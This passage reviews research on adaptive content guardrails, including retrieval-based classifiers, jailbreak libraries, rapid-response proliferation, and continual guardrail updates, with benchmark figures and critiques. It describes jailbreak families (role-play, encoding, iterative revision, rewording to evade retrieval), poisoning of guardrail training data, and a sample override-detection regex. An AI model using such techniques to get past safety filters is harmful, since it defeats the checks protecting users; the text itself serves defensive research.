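| 0 | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.917 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.966 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 | 0.973 |
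| 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 | 0.977 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.985 |

About 16% of I2P++ is unsafe, so random guessing would score about 0.16. Class-RAG with its original library did little better, and the model without retrieval scored 0.165. Little of what either model had learned from CoPro carried over to requests from real users.

The rise to 0.791 shows that Class-RAG can adapt to a new source once it has labelled examples from it, which could be very useful to a maintainer who has already collected some of the new attacks. The rise does not show that the system generalizes to new sources, because by then the library contained examples that resembled the test requests. The 0.229 better indicates how the filter would perform before anyone had collected such examples.

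Even the adaptation may partly rely on a shortcut, because every unsafe text in I2P++ is a request to an image generator and every safe one is a photo caption. A classifier could score well just by distinguishing requests from captions. Harmless requests from the same online gallery would have made a fairer comparison.

Adding 212 examples produced more than half of the improvement. Chen and colleagues selected these examples from a labelled pool of over 9,000 by grouping similar texts and keeping one representative of each group, then repeating the grouping to make the smaller libraries. However, someone who has found only 212 examples of a new attack has no larger pool to select from.

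Disguises can also interfere with the search. With the full library, inserting punctuation into the I2P++ texts lowered AUPRC from 0.791 to 0.318, probably because it changed their embeddings and so the system fetched less relevant examples. One sample prompt in the paper contains a request for a picture of a clock tower, written with stray spaces inside the words. The fetched examples are about old men, a dancer at a festival and a laughing child, although the library may have contained nothing closer.

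### Irrelevant and mislabelled examples

Fetching poor matches can be worse than fetching none. On unaltered I2P++ requests, Class-RAG scored 0.377 with no examples in its prompt, but 0.229 with four from the original library. On Unsafe Diffusion, it scored 0.959 with none and 0.917 with four. The classifier had learned to rely on its references, and apparently did so even when they were irrelevant.

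With the enlarged library, the score on unaltered I2P++ requests was 0.795 with two references and 0.839 with eight. Extra references helped more with disguised text, and the average score including disguised requests rose from 0.632 with two references to 0.715 with six, then only to 0.721 with eight. Each extra reference makes the prompt longer, whereas a larger library adds little computation per request. The few-shot guard in the next section fetches five references.

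Chen and colleagues also replaced their general-purpose embedding model with a small one that Meta had trained on moderation data. The average fell from 0.938 to 0.912 on CoPro and from 0.920 to 0.901 on the out-of-distribution test. That is below the 0.915 that the classifier without retrieval achieved, so the choice of embedding model determined whether retrieval helped.

To check that the classifier follows its references, the researchers swapped every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The classifier changed its answer on 99.5% of the safe requests but only 12.3% of the unsafe ones, a difference they attribute to Llama 3's safety training. A new example may therefore fix a missed attack more easily than a false alarm. Users of the steerable filter similarly found it easier to block a category than to unblock one.

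However, with the swapped library, the classifier called about 93% of all requests unsafe. The many changed answers on safe requests could mean that the model follows its references, or that it answers "unsafe" whenever the references contradict its own assessment. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The paper also reports no false positive rate at a fixed threshold, so the results give little indication of how many false alarms the filter would raise in use.

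### Results from other teams

Two later papers compare their own systems with Class-RAG. In *CARO*, Wu, Lu and Mou (2026) tested it on Chinese posts in six categories, including gambling, violence and biased remarks. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, Class-RAG averaged an F1 of 75.5, against 84.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. They removed near-duplicates from the data, which probably left fewer close matches for Class-RAG to fetch.

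Their examples show that a search can find texts on the same topic as the input but miss the issue it raises. One harmless comment asked why someone had needed to mention that a roommate came from Inner Mongolia. The fetched texts included a complaint about landlords from another region of China. Both concern people's regional origins, but the commenter was objecting to the kind of generalization made in the complaint. Wu and colleagues instead train a model to write its own comparison cases.

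*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for Class-RAG on posts from the Chinese platform RedNote that set men and women against each other. Class-RAG's recall, averaged over four risk levels, was 78.6%, compared with 76.6% for fine-tuning. After new exemptions changed the correct label of a fifth of the posts, recall fell to 66.1% for Class-RAG and 65.6% for fine-tuning. Relabelling the library should have let Class-RAG adapt, but the paper does not report whether anyone did so. The nearly equal falls suggest that the old labels may have remained.

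CaseLaw fetches the 16 most similar past cases, and each one that is close enough to the post counts as a vote for its label. The final decision doesn't use a language model. If no case is close enough, the post goes to a person. After the researchers relabelled the affected cases, CaseLaw's recall was 82.8%, almost the same as before the change.

CaseLaw worked much better with a large and varied library. F1 was 64.0 with 1,000 cases and 83.8 with 40,000. It fell to 69.5 when three quarters of the 40,000 belonged to groups of near-duplicates, and to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the least common. Class-RAG guards against unequal labels by fetching equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. But both unsafe examples could still be copies of the same jailbreak, so storing many close variants of one attack may help less than storing the same number of different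 attacks.

Performance also depends on which text the system embeds. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, CaseLaw's recall for unsafe posts was 64.6% when it compared the full text and 85.2% when a specially trained model first extracted the suspicious passages and summarized the main claim. Lu and colleagues trained that model on 100,000 annotated posts, so a system that needs no retraining for a policy change can still need a lot of labelled data beforehand.

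### A library of known jailbreaks

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, apply retrieval to jailbreaks and add further checks in case the search fails. Their system has three stages:

1. It compares a new prompt with about 2,400 stored prompts, mostly from public jailbreak collections, and computes a score from the three most similar.
2. If the prompt passes, a language model compares it with summaries of the techniques in 30 research papers on jailbreaks.
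3. If it passes again, the protected model answers. Unless the answer is already a refusal, the system compares it with about 900 stored answers to successful jailbreaks.

The prompt library is meant to contain only jailbreaks, so any close match counts against a prompt. The system flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One was a request for a day's itinerary in Rome, which matched a stored request for a travel plan. The stored request looks harmless too, so the false alarm came from a bad entry in the library.

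GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an older model with weak safeguards, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%. But some of the stored prompts were made with the tested techniques, and several of the 30 papers introduced those techniques. The comparison therefore mostly measures how well GuardrailAgent recognizes known techniques. GuardrailAgent caught every prompt built on a fixed role-play template, but only 75.6% of those from PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt to get past another.

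The same difference appeared when the library started empty and the system stored only attacks that passed the input checks but were caught by the answer check. For several fixed templates, a few stored prompts were enough to detect nearly all attacks. Detection improved much less for prompts from PAIR, which vary more in meaning. Across all attack types, detection at the input rose from 3.3% to 80% after the system had processed about 90 attacks.

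To test the dependence on similarity directly, Chang and colleagues took 1,440 jailbreaks and reworded them to look unlike the stored prompts.

| Jailbreaks remaining | Reworded | Original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Passed the stored-prompt comparison | 232 (16.1%) | Not reported |
| Passed both input checks | 48 (3.3%) | About 99 (6.9%) |
| Obtained forbidden output | 20 (1.4%) | About 71 (4.9%) |

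The comparison with technique summaries stopped 184 of the 232 prompts that passed retrieval. A summary can describe a trick, such as asking the model to play an unrestricted character, however the prompt is worded. Of the 48 prompts that reached the protected model, 28 failed. The paper does not report how many of these the answer check blocked and how many would have failed anyway.

The extra checks averaged 6.8 seconds per prompt for the input stages and 3.6 seconds for the answer check. Most of that time was spent waiting for an outside language model. Class-RAG needs only a search and a single token from its classifier.

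Rewording made the attacks less successful overall, perhaps because it removed some of what made them work on the model or made their technique easier to recognize. However, the rewording was designed to defeat only the stored-prompt comparison. An attacker who also revised prompts in response to the later checks could succeed more often than 20 times in 1,440.

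## Blocking a jailbreak after seeing one example

GuardrailAgent and Class-RAG needed dozens or hundreds of examples to adapt, but a maintainer who has just discovered a jailbreak may have only one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from that one example if a language model first writes a thousand imitations of it. They tried the imitations in five defences, including a fine-tuned guard and a few-shot guard built on the same model.

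### Adapting to attacks after they appear

Peng and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples of one, quickly block the whole class. They call this rapid response. Most jailbreak researchers look for a defence that withstands every attack, but Peng and colleagues doubted that anyone would find one soon. Attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of their release, and in image recognition, a decade of work and thousands of papers on adversarial inputs had brought little progress.

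Later evidence mostly supports their starting point. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that guards such as Meta's Llama Guard stopped as few as 12% of attacks when the type of jailbreak was missing from their training data. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* still said that no system on the market was perfectly robust. Fixed defences have improved, though. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Anthropic's method had by then, for the first time, allowed no universal jailbreaks, meaning jailbreaks that work on many different requests.

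### The benchmark

The researchers' benchmark, RapidResponseBench, covers six families of jailbreak. In each family, the defender sees examples of one version but not of a variant.

| Family | Version the defender sees | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated revision | Another model rewrites a request until it works | Adds misspellings, translated words and stray characters |
| Disguise as another task | Puts the request inside a table or script to complete | Puts it inside a paragraph to complete |
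| Changed rules | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks it to begin by agreeing |
| Many examples | Shows the model many replies that comply | Shows it even more |
| Gradual escalation | Leads up to the request over several turns | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Encoding | Writes the request in one of two codes | Uses a third code |

The researchers ran every attack on three sets of 100 harmful requests, one to produce training examples, one to test the seen version, and one to test the variant. No request appears in more than one set, but some may be near-duplicates. For example, two requests in the paper's appendix ask for a bomb made from household items.

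The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all current models in 2024. Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, screened each model's user input but not its replies. Checking only inputs lets a system show users the reply as the model writes it. An attack succeeded if it got past the guard and the model then gave a harmful reply, as judged by a larger Llama 3 model.

To measure false alarms, the researchers counted refusals on WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT. They used only messages that automatic filters had passed as appropriate.

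The many-examples attack never got past Llama Guard 2 in its ordinary form, because it contains openly harmful text. The researchers got it through by adding statements that the text was safe. The guard is a language model, and it followed instructions in the message it was judging. Even with this change, the attack never succeeded on GPT-4o, so the researchers left it out for that model.

### Writing a thousand imitations

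Proliferation starts with one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The researchers gave both to Llama 3.1 70B, which summarized the jailbreak's strategy and then wrote a new jailbreak that applied it to the new request. They made 1,000 attempts per jailbreak family, spread over many requests.

The imitations keep the jailbreak's technique but change the harmful request, so a classifier cannot succeed by recognizing a single forbidden topic. It could still rely on a phrase that the generator copied into every imitation.

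The generator sometimes failed to produce a harmful request. One imitation was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but asked how to build an emergency warning device. Another was supposed to ask for help hacking into a network, but decoded to a muddled question about ensuring secure access. The paper describes no step for removing such failures, so they probably entered the training data as jailbreaks. A guard trained on harmless encoded questions labelled as attacks could learn to block anything encoded. This would improve its score on the benchmark's encoded attacks, and the false alarms would show up in the WildChat results only if WildChat contained enough harmless encoded messages.

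### Five ways to use the imitations

All five defences use the observed jailbreaks, the imitations and harmless messages from WildChat.

The first consists of text patterns. For each jailbreak and each imitation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a regular expression, which is a formula describing a set of strings. An invented one might be:

```
pretend (you are|to be) .* (no|without) (rules|limits)
```

Here `|` means "or" and `.*` stands for any text. The pattern catches "Pretend to be a chemist with no rules", whatever request follows, but misses "Play a chemist who answers to nobody". A program checks that each pattern matches its jailbreak and none of a set of harmless messages. If a pattern fails, Claude receives an explanation and tries again, up to five times in total. The filter then blocks any message that matches at least one pattern.

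Another defence is a small classifier that works on embeddings like those in Class-RAG's search. For an embedding x, it computes

p(jailbreak) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training chooses b and the weights w so that jailbreaks get high values and harmless messages get low ones. The researchers counted errors on harmless messages five times as heavily as errors on jailbreaks, to discourage false alarms.

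To build the fine-tuned guard, the researchers trained Llama Guard 2 on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks, nearly all of them imitations, and an equal number of harmless messages. They went through the data once, using LoRA, the method from the study of illicit promotions that takes less compute than full fine-tuning. After training, they adjusted the guard's threshold until the system refused as many messages as it had before.

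The few-shot guard also uses Llama Guard 2 but doesn't change its weights. It stores the jailbreaks and imitations in a retrieval library. For each new message, it fetches the five stored prompts whose embeddings are most similar to the message's and adds them to the guard's prompt as demonstrations.

The last defence adds a short suffix to messages instead of blocking them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the suffix to remind the protected model of its principles, and revises it until the model refuses the jailbreak but still answers a harmless prompt. When a new message arrives, the system looks up the suffix for a similar stored jailbreak and appends it.

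### Results after one example per family

With one observed example per family, the fine-tuned guard cut attack success by 99.6% on the seen versions and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over the three protected models. If an attack had worked 40% of the time before, these cuts would lower its success rate to 0.16% for the seen version and about 2.6% for the variant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 430 tries for a 50% chance of success with the seen version and about 27 with the variant.

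The 99.6% reduction is less precise than it looks. It means that the number of successful attacks fell by a factor of about 240. If each family contributed 100 test attacks per model, there were 1,700 in total, so at most about seven can have succeeded after the update. A few more or fewer successes would change the factor a great deal.

Text patterns also did very well on the seen versions, reducing attack success more than 15-fold after one example. On the variants, they lost much more of their effect than the fine-tuned guard did, as expected of a method that matches wording. The embedding classifier also became much less effective on the variants. The defensive suffix sometimes worked better on variants than on seen attacks, perhaps because a reminder of the model's principles depends less on the attacker's wording.

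Peng and colleagues then varied the number of imitations. With none, the fine-tuned guard let 12% of attacks succeed, averaged over seen versions and variants. With 1,000 attempted imitations per family, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. In the test without imitations, they repeated the observed jailbreaks until the training set was the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than additional training.

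Without imitations, the defensive suffix worked better than the fine-tuned guard and the text patterns. Adding imitations helped the suffix little but roughly halved attack success against the text patterns and the embedding classifier. The "one example" in the headline result is therefore the number of attacks someone has to find. The fine-tuned guard still needed thousands of training examples and a language model that would write them.

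The quality of that language model mattered less. Replacing the weakest generator (8 billion weights) with the strongest (405 billion) lowered attack success against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, although some larger generators did worse than smaller ones. The other defences hardly benefited from a stronger generator.

### The few-shot guard against the fine-tuned guard

The two guards start from the same model and the same observed attacks, so their results compare prompting with fine-tuning fairly directly. Peng and colleagues plot the few-shot guard's scores without printing the values, but they rank the guard against the other defences in the text.

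| | Fine-tuned guard | Few-shot guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success of seen attacks | Cut by 99.6%, the largest reduction of the five | Smaller reduction |
| Success of variants | Cut by 93.6%, the largest reduction of the five | Smaller reduction, but less loss from seen attacks to variants than text patterns or embeddings |
| Refusals of harmless messages | Smallest increase of the five | Larger increase |
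| Effect of a stronger generator | About 40% fewer successful attacks | Little benefit |

Fine-tuning performed best on all three measures, but some of its lead may come from threshold adjustment, which the researchers describe only for the fine-tuned guard. A few-shot guard whose demonstrations push every score towards "unsafe" would refuse more harmless messages, and raising its threshold could prevent some of those refusals.

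The demonstrations probably do push scores that way. According to the appendix, the few-shot guard fetches only jailbreaks, so even a request for a cake recipe is shown to the model with five attacks and no harmless example. Zhao and colleagues found a bias towards frequent labels, so fetching equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, as Class-RAG does, might have helped.

The fine-tuned guard, by contrast, was trained on thousands of harmless messages from WildChat, which was also used in the refusal test. Peng and colleagues suspect that this shared source partly explains the guard's low refusal rate. Its advantage could shrink on harmless messages from another source, where adding harmless prompts also helped Shire and Kim's detector less.

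Prompt length may also have hurt the few-shot guard's performance. Llama Guard 2 can read 8,192 tokens, and the researchers cut text from the middle of any longer prompt. Some of the stored attacks are whole conversations or long lists of examples, so five of them could use up much of that space. The paper does not report how often prompts were cut.

Demonstrations can also weaken a model's attention to its instructions. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested them with two kinds of defensive prompt. The demonstrations raised the safety rate by up to 4.5% when the prompt gave the model a role, such as a safe assistant, and lowered it by up to 21.2% when the prompt described a task. A guard's prompt also describes a task, but the prompts in that study went to the protected model itself, so the result may not apply to guards.

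McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking with different guards. Their few-shot-prompted classifier, which checked both inputs and outputs, outperformed the fine-tuned safety model ShieldGemma across three attacks and two datasets. But ShieldGemma is a ready-made model, whereas Peng and colleagues fine-tuned their guard on imitations of the test attacks. Fine-tuning on the attack at hand can therefore beat prompting, even if a good prompt beats a guard fine-tuned for general use.

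A few-shot guard should at least be faster to update, since it needs only new entries in its library, but the time saved may be small. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts the time to create a new classifier from proliferated data at 30 to 40 minutes. Evaluating it takes another one to two hours, and deploying it can take days. A careful operator would test and release a new few-shot library in much the same way.

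### Proliferation on attacks written by people

Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, also tested proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an early version of its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, generated imitations of the earlier half and trained a classifier on the imitations. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

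This is stronger evidence than the benchmark in one respect, because the attackers decided how the later attacks would differ from the earlier ones, whereas Peng and colleagues designed the benchmark's variants themselves. But the classifier learned from around 8,000 prompts instead of one per family. Anthropic also divided the data after the prompts had been written, so the people who wrote the later ones had never faced the retrained classifier and had no reason to avoid what it had learned.

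After the retraining, false positives on GPQA-bio, a set of advanced biology questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Tests on WildChat might not have shown this increase. Anthropic attributes it to more blocking of general biology and expects that adding harmless biology examples to the training data would mostly fix it.

### Variants, new techniques and attackers who adapt

The defender has seen an example of every attack family, although Peng and colleagues call their variants out-of-distribution. A request in a third code, for example, still belongs to the family of encoded requests. The 93.6% therefore does not measure how well the guard would handle a new technique. To test that, they would have had to leave a whole family out of the training data. The average also combines variants that closely resemble the examples with variants that differ greatly from them. Showing the model more examples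 of compliance barely changes the attack, whereas encoding an entire conversation changes nearly every word of it.

Anthropic has found that defending against one category of jailbreak can also help against entirely new ones, and argues that repeated patching should therefore make its system more robust over time. How often a defense helps against a new technique probably depends on what the old and new attacks have in common.

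The researchers also generated the benchmark's test attacks in advance, so no attacker revised a prompt after the updated guard had blocked it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know which rapid-response method a developer uses may design attacks to exploit its weaknesses.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and a guard that retrieves safety rules against two attack methods that learn from failed attempts. A guard that had blocked a fixed attack almost every time failed in about one in three episodes once the attacker adapted. The guards never changed, so the experiment does not test rapid response, which would learn from the attacks that got through. Still, it means the 99.6% and 93.6% figures are probably too optimistic for a guard facing a persistent attacker between updates. Later self-updating guardrails try to reduce this problem.

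Updating a classifier from attacks gives attackers another target, the generated training data. *Rapid Poison* reports that an attacker can corrupt this data so that the updated classifier blocks harmless messages with a chosen feature or lets certain jailbreaks through.

### When late detection is tolerable

Rapid response lets the first attacks succeed, and it can start only when someone notices them. In the benchmark, this happens automatically. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognize a harmful reply after sending it, even if checking every reply beforehand would be too slow or expensive. The assumption is reasonable for many attacks, because a later review can use a larger model or a person. But if the review also misses an attack, the defender has no example to work from.

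Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists several ways to find successful attacks: slower monitoring systems that examine traffic afterwards, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and outside firms that watch public forums and black markets. The company adopted proliferation for Claude Opus 4's classifiers and aimed to strengthen them within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak.

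Peng and colleagues describe when such a delay is acceptable. Developers have to find new jailbreaks before malicious users can do much with them, which is more likely if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-intentioned and use similar techniques. Developers also need procedures to test and release updates quickly, and a method that generalizes to whatever attackers try next. Finally, each failure must do little harm, which developers have less control over.

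Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds 50 times a day, the developer notices it after three days, and the update takes another two. By then the jailbreak has produced 250 forbidden replies. If everyone switches to a variant and the update blocks 93.6% of the attempts that would have succeeded, about three a day still get through. This may be acceptable if the replies contain swear words, but not if one reply is enough to cause a disaster. A better update would not prevent the first 250 replies.

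Developers may have time to respond before some serious harms occur. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker may need long access to a jailbroken model, or may try minor requests before dangerous ones, which would warn the developer. Anthropic relies on the need for long access in its plans to guard against biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It also expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which would repeatedly interrupt anyone who depended on them.

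These are judgements about how attackers would behave, and the classifier results cannot confirm them. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a small amount of help. The company has since published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks (SecurityBrief UK, 2026). These ratings could help developers decide which jailbreaks can wait for an update.

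## Updating a deployed guardrail as attacks change

Peng and colleagues updated each guard once, but a deployed guardrail needs repeated updates. Each update can make the guardrail lose some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also make the guardrail flag too many harmless inputs, because the examples that prompt an update are usually attacks.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) names three classical remedies for forgetting. Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. Regularization discourages changes to weights that matter for old tasks. Model-based methods change the model's structure, for example by giving a new task its own weights.

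### How Sangfor finds a failure

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated system that the Chinese security company Sangfor Technologies has used since April 2026 to update its commercial guardrail. The guardrail is a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. It labels a request, or a request with its reply, as harmful or harmless, and adds a harm category and a reason. The original version was trained on about 200,000 examples and went into service on 30 March.

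The system deals with two kinds of failure. The first is a new jailbreak technique that disguises a familiar kind of harm, for example by rewriting a request for an explosive in classical Chinese. Sangfor's security team collects these techniques by hand from customers, its own attack exercises, research papers and online forums. The second is a category of harm missing from the training data, such as coaching in how to gamble. Customers report most of these categories.

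An automatic check looks for categories that nobody has reported. It turns each conversation x into an embedding and compares it with its ten nearest neighbours x₁ to x₁₀ in the training data:

novelty(x) = average of (1 − cos(x, xᵢ)) over the ten neighbours

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a conversation close to the training data scores near 0. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's own scores. Even if traffic never changed, it would keep about 10,000 of every million conversations. It therefore groups similar ones and sends a group to the security team only if it contains at least 30 conversations.

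A person then decides whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise. A failure counts as confirmed only after this decision. Ming and colleagues keep the human step because it makes the system harder to poison with false examples.

The team writes a description of each confirmed failure and attaches at least 30 examples. The description for gambling, for instance, covers text that helps or encourages people to gamble, but not text that merely mentions odds. This takes about two hours.

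### From 30 examples to a new version

Three agents, programs built around language models, carry out the remaining steps. The generation agent writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, it derives rewriting rules from the 30 examples and applies them to plain requests that Sangfor has already labelled. For classical Chinese, one rule replaces modern grammar with archaic grammar, and another replaces explicit words with allusions. Each rewritten request keeps its original label.

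This resembles proliferation, except that harmless requests are disguised too, so the guardrail cannot rely on the disguise to identify harmful ones. For a new category of harm, the agent imitates the examples and also writes harmless texts on the same topic, such as a warning against gambling.

The validation agent checks every label against the team's description and returns faulty examples for repair. It then runs the deployed guardrail on each remaining example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail makes even one mistake or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less.

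The agent keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones. It adds one easy example for every two hard ones for the label that the guardrail handles better, and one for every four for the other label. With 1,500 hard harmful examples and 500 hard harmless ones, it would add 375 easy harmful examples and 250 easy harmless ones.

In the gambling round, training on hard examples alone gave 89.9% recall and an 8.8% false positive rate, compared with 98.9% and 1.5% for the mixture of easy and hard examples. Training on all 4,000 examples worked almost as well as the mixture, so selecting examples mainly saves computation.

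The routing agent trains the new version and deploys it if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has not dropped by more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If F1 is below 90, the generation agent starts again. Otherwise, the routing agent adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms. After two failures, a person takes over.

Sangfor guards against forgetting with a thorough form of replay. Each round starts from the original Qwen3 model and trains it on the examples kept from every round so far. The training set keeps growing, but later rounds don't inherit the weights from a failed round. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the security team's manual process.

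### Results after six rounds

Ming and colleagues followed six threats, one per round. The table shows F1 on each, in the order in which Sangfor dealt with them.

| Threat (F1) | Original version | Just before its own round | Just after | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
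| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests written as equations | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The updates caused very little forgetting. By the end, the guardrail's score on each threat was at most 0.6 points lower than in that threat's own round. On six general safety benchmarks, changes in F1 ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.0.

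The guardrail learned to detect each threat mainly from examples of that threat, and examples of other threats helped little. Five rounds of updates raised its F1 on requests written as equations from 58.0 to only 68.7, while a filter that flagged every message in that test would score 62.

The test messages for these six threats came from production traffic, apart from a few harmless ones that the security team wrote, which makes them a better test than the generator's own output. However, Sangfor collected mostly messages that the guardrail had misjudged, so the scores do not show how well it handles ordinary traffic. The published scores also match the ones Sangfor used to decide whether a version could go into service. Sangfor apparently used the same test sets for both, which would make the published scores somewhat optimistic.

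Ming and colleagues also tested the guardrail on attacks from three published jailbreak methods that use the same kinds of disguise. These test sets contain no harmless messages, so precision is always 100% and F1 is higher than recall. Converted from F1 to recall, the results rose from 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 70% to 94% for role-play and from 56% to 86% for symbolic logic. The gains therefore extend to attacks from another source, but the guardrail still misses 6% to 14% of them.

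The evidence on harmless messages is thinner. The update cut the false positive rate on gambling from 17.8% to 1.5%. On role-play, the original version caught 97% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones, and the update cut this false positive rate to 1.7%. These harmless messages are a demanding test because they resemble threats, but Ming and colleagues give no false positive rate for ordinary traffic.

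In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, including these six. It did not handle an attack in a language with little text online, because the models that generate its training data are weak in such languages. The system also cannot yet handle attacks spread over several turns.

### Learning from unfamiliar prompts

Sangfor relies on people to confirm failures. In *AdaptiveGuard*, researchers from Monash University and elsewhere tried to get the guardrail to find new jailbreaks by itself. They first gave Llama Guard 100 unsafe prompts, in plain English and disguised in three ways.

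| Form of the unsafe prompts | Share that Llama Guard detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 72 |
| Split into pieces inside a role-play instruction | 50 |
| Hidden in program code | 20 |
| Encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits | 12 |

Their own guardrail is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size of the Llama Guard model. It judges whether a prompt is unfamiliar from its internal representation x, a list of numbers taken from a late layer. The researchers compute the average representation μ of the safe training prompts and that of the unsafe ones. They then measure the new prompt's distance to each average:

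d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix Σ records how much the numbers normally vary, both individually and together. With only one number, the formula gives the distance in standard deviations, so a gap of 3 counts as 0.6 if the standard deviation is 5, and as 6 if it is 0.5. The guardrail treats a prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller of its two distances exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the 99th percentile for the training data.

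In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 ordinary prompts, the method found 95.5% of the jailbreaks with 96.8% precision. These figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. If jailbreaks are rare in live traffic, most of the prompts it flags there would be ordinary.

Each unfamiliar prompt triggers a small update with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The guardrail reached its best detection rate on a new technique after a median of two updates, each using one prompt. The most updates any technique needed was 38. Each technique had about 50 prompts for training and 50 others for testing.

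Both sets came from the same ten ways of disguising a prompt, so the test measures how well the guardrail recognizes new instances of attacks it has already seen. Two examples may well be enough to recognize a fixed template. The updates also used only unsafe prompts, and the researchers never tested harmless prompts in the same disguises, so a guardrail that learned to block all Base64 text would do just as well on this test. In live use, something would have to decide whether an unfamiliar prompt was harmful before the guardrail learned from it.

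On ordinary prompts, F1 stayed at about 85% and varied by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA lowered it to 80%. The researchers take this as evidence that LoRA reduces forgetting. However, two thirds of these prompts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every one would also have an F1 of about 80%, only five points below LoRA's. Full fine-tuning may therefore have produced a guardrail that blocks nearly everything. The paper does not report the false positive rate, which would show whether it did.

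The researchers also trained a single guardrail on all ten techniques, one after another. It detected 100% of the test prompts. When they stopped training on each technique once detection reached 95%, it detected 98% on average. They conclude that the guardrail can still detect earlier attacks after learning new ones. But as they describe the procedure, they tested each technique immediately after training on it, so the results cannot show whether the guardrail still detected the first technique after learning the tenth.

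Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. It scored close to Sangfor's guardrail on some of the disguised attacks, but only 18.8 on false claims about territory and 70.1 on dangerous safety advice. Both of these threats consist of plain sentences, so AdaptiveGuard did not recognize them as unfamiliar and never updated. Unusual form is therefore a poor way to detect new kinds of harm, though it is useful for detecting new jailbreaks.

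### Training against an evolving attacker

A developer can also invent attacks instead of waiting for them. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that collects disguises from public sources, combines and alters them, and tries them on the guardrail until one works. The guardrail starts as Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and goes through 20 rounds of training.

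Each round uses 500 examples, of which 90% are harmless. Half are plain and half are disguised, and the generator disguises both harmless and harmful requests. Unlike Sangfor, Qi and colleagues start each round from the previous version of the guardrail, so it could lose its ordinary abilities. The plain prompts help preserve them.

The finished guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine public benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. It allowed nearly all the prompts in six sets of ordinary questions. Among harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it allowed 97.6% of the XSTest set but only 80.0% of JBB-Benign. Every other guardrail in the comparison did worse on that set.

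The harmless training prompts were essential, as the results on JBB-Benign and on PIQA, the everyday-task test also used on GPT-3, show.

| Training data | JBB-Benign passed (%) | PIQA passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts, both disguised | 80.0 | 98.8 |
| Harmless prompts left plain | 59.0 | 81.5 |
| No harmless prompts | 25.0 | 58.2 |

Leaving out the disguised harmless prompts, or all the harmless prompts, raised recall, the share of attacks caught. Choosing a guardrail by recall alone would have led to one that blocks four in ten everyday questions.

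The generator did not produce the nine benchmarks, so the guardrail did more than learn to recognize the generator's style. But most of the improvement did not depend on an evolving attacker. Training on a fixed set of attacks from the finished generator gave 89.6%, and letting an unchanging generator respond to the guardrail gave 92.5%.

Qi and colleagues checked for forgetting by saving the generator and the guardrail at several stages and testing them against each other. Later guardrails resisted earlier generators better than earlier guardrails had. Later generators also did better against earlier guardrails, and one got past the earliest saved guardrail 84% of the time.

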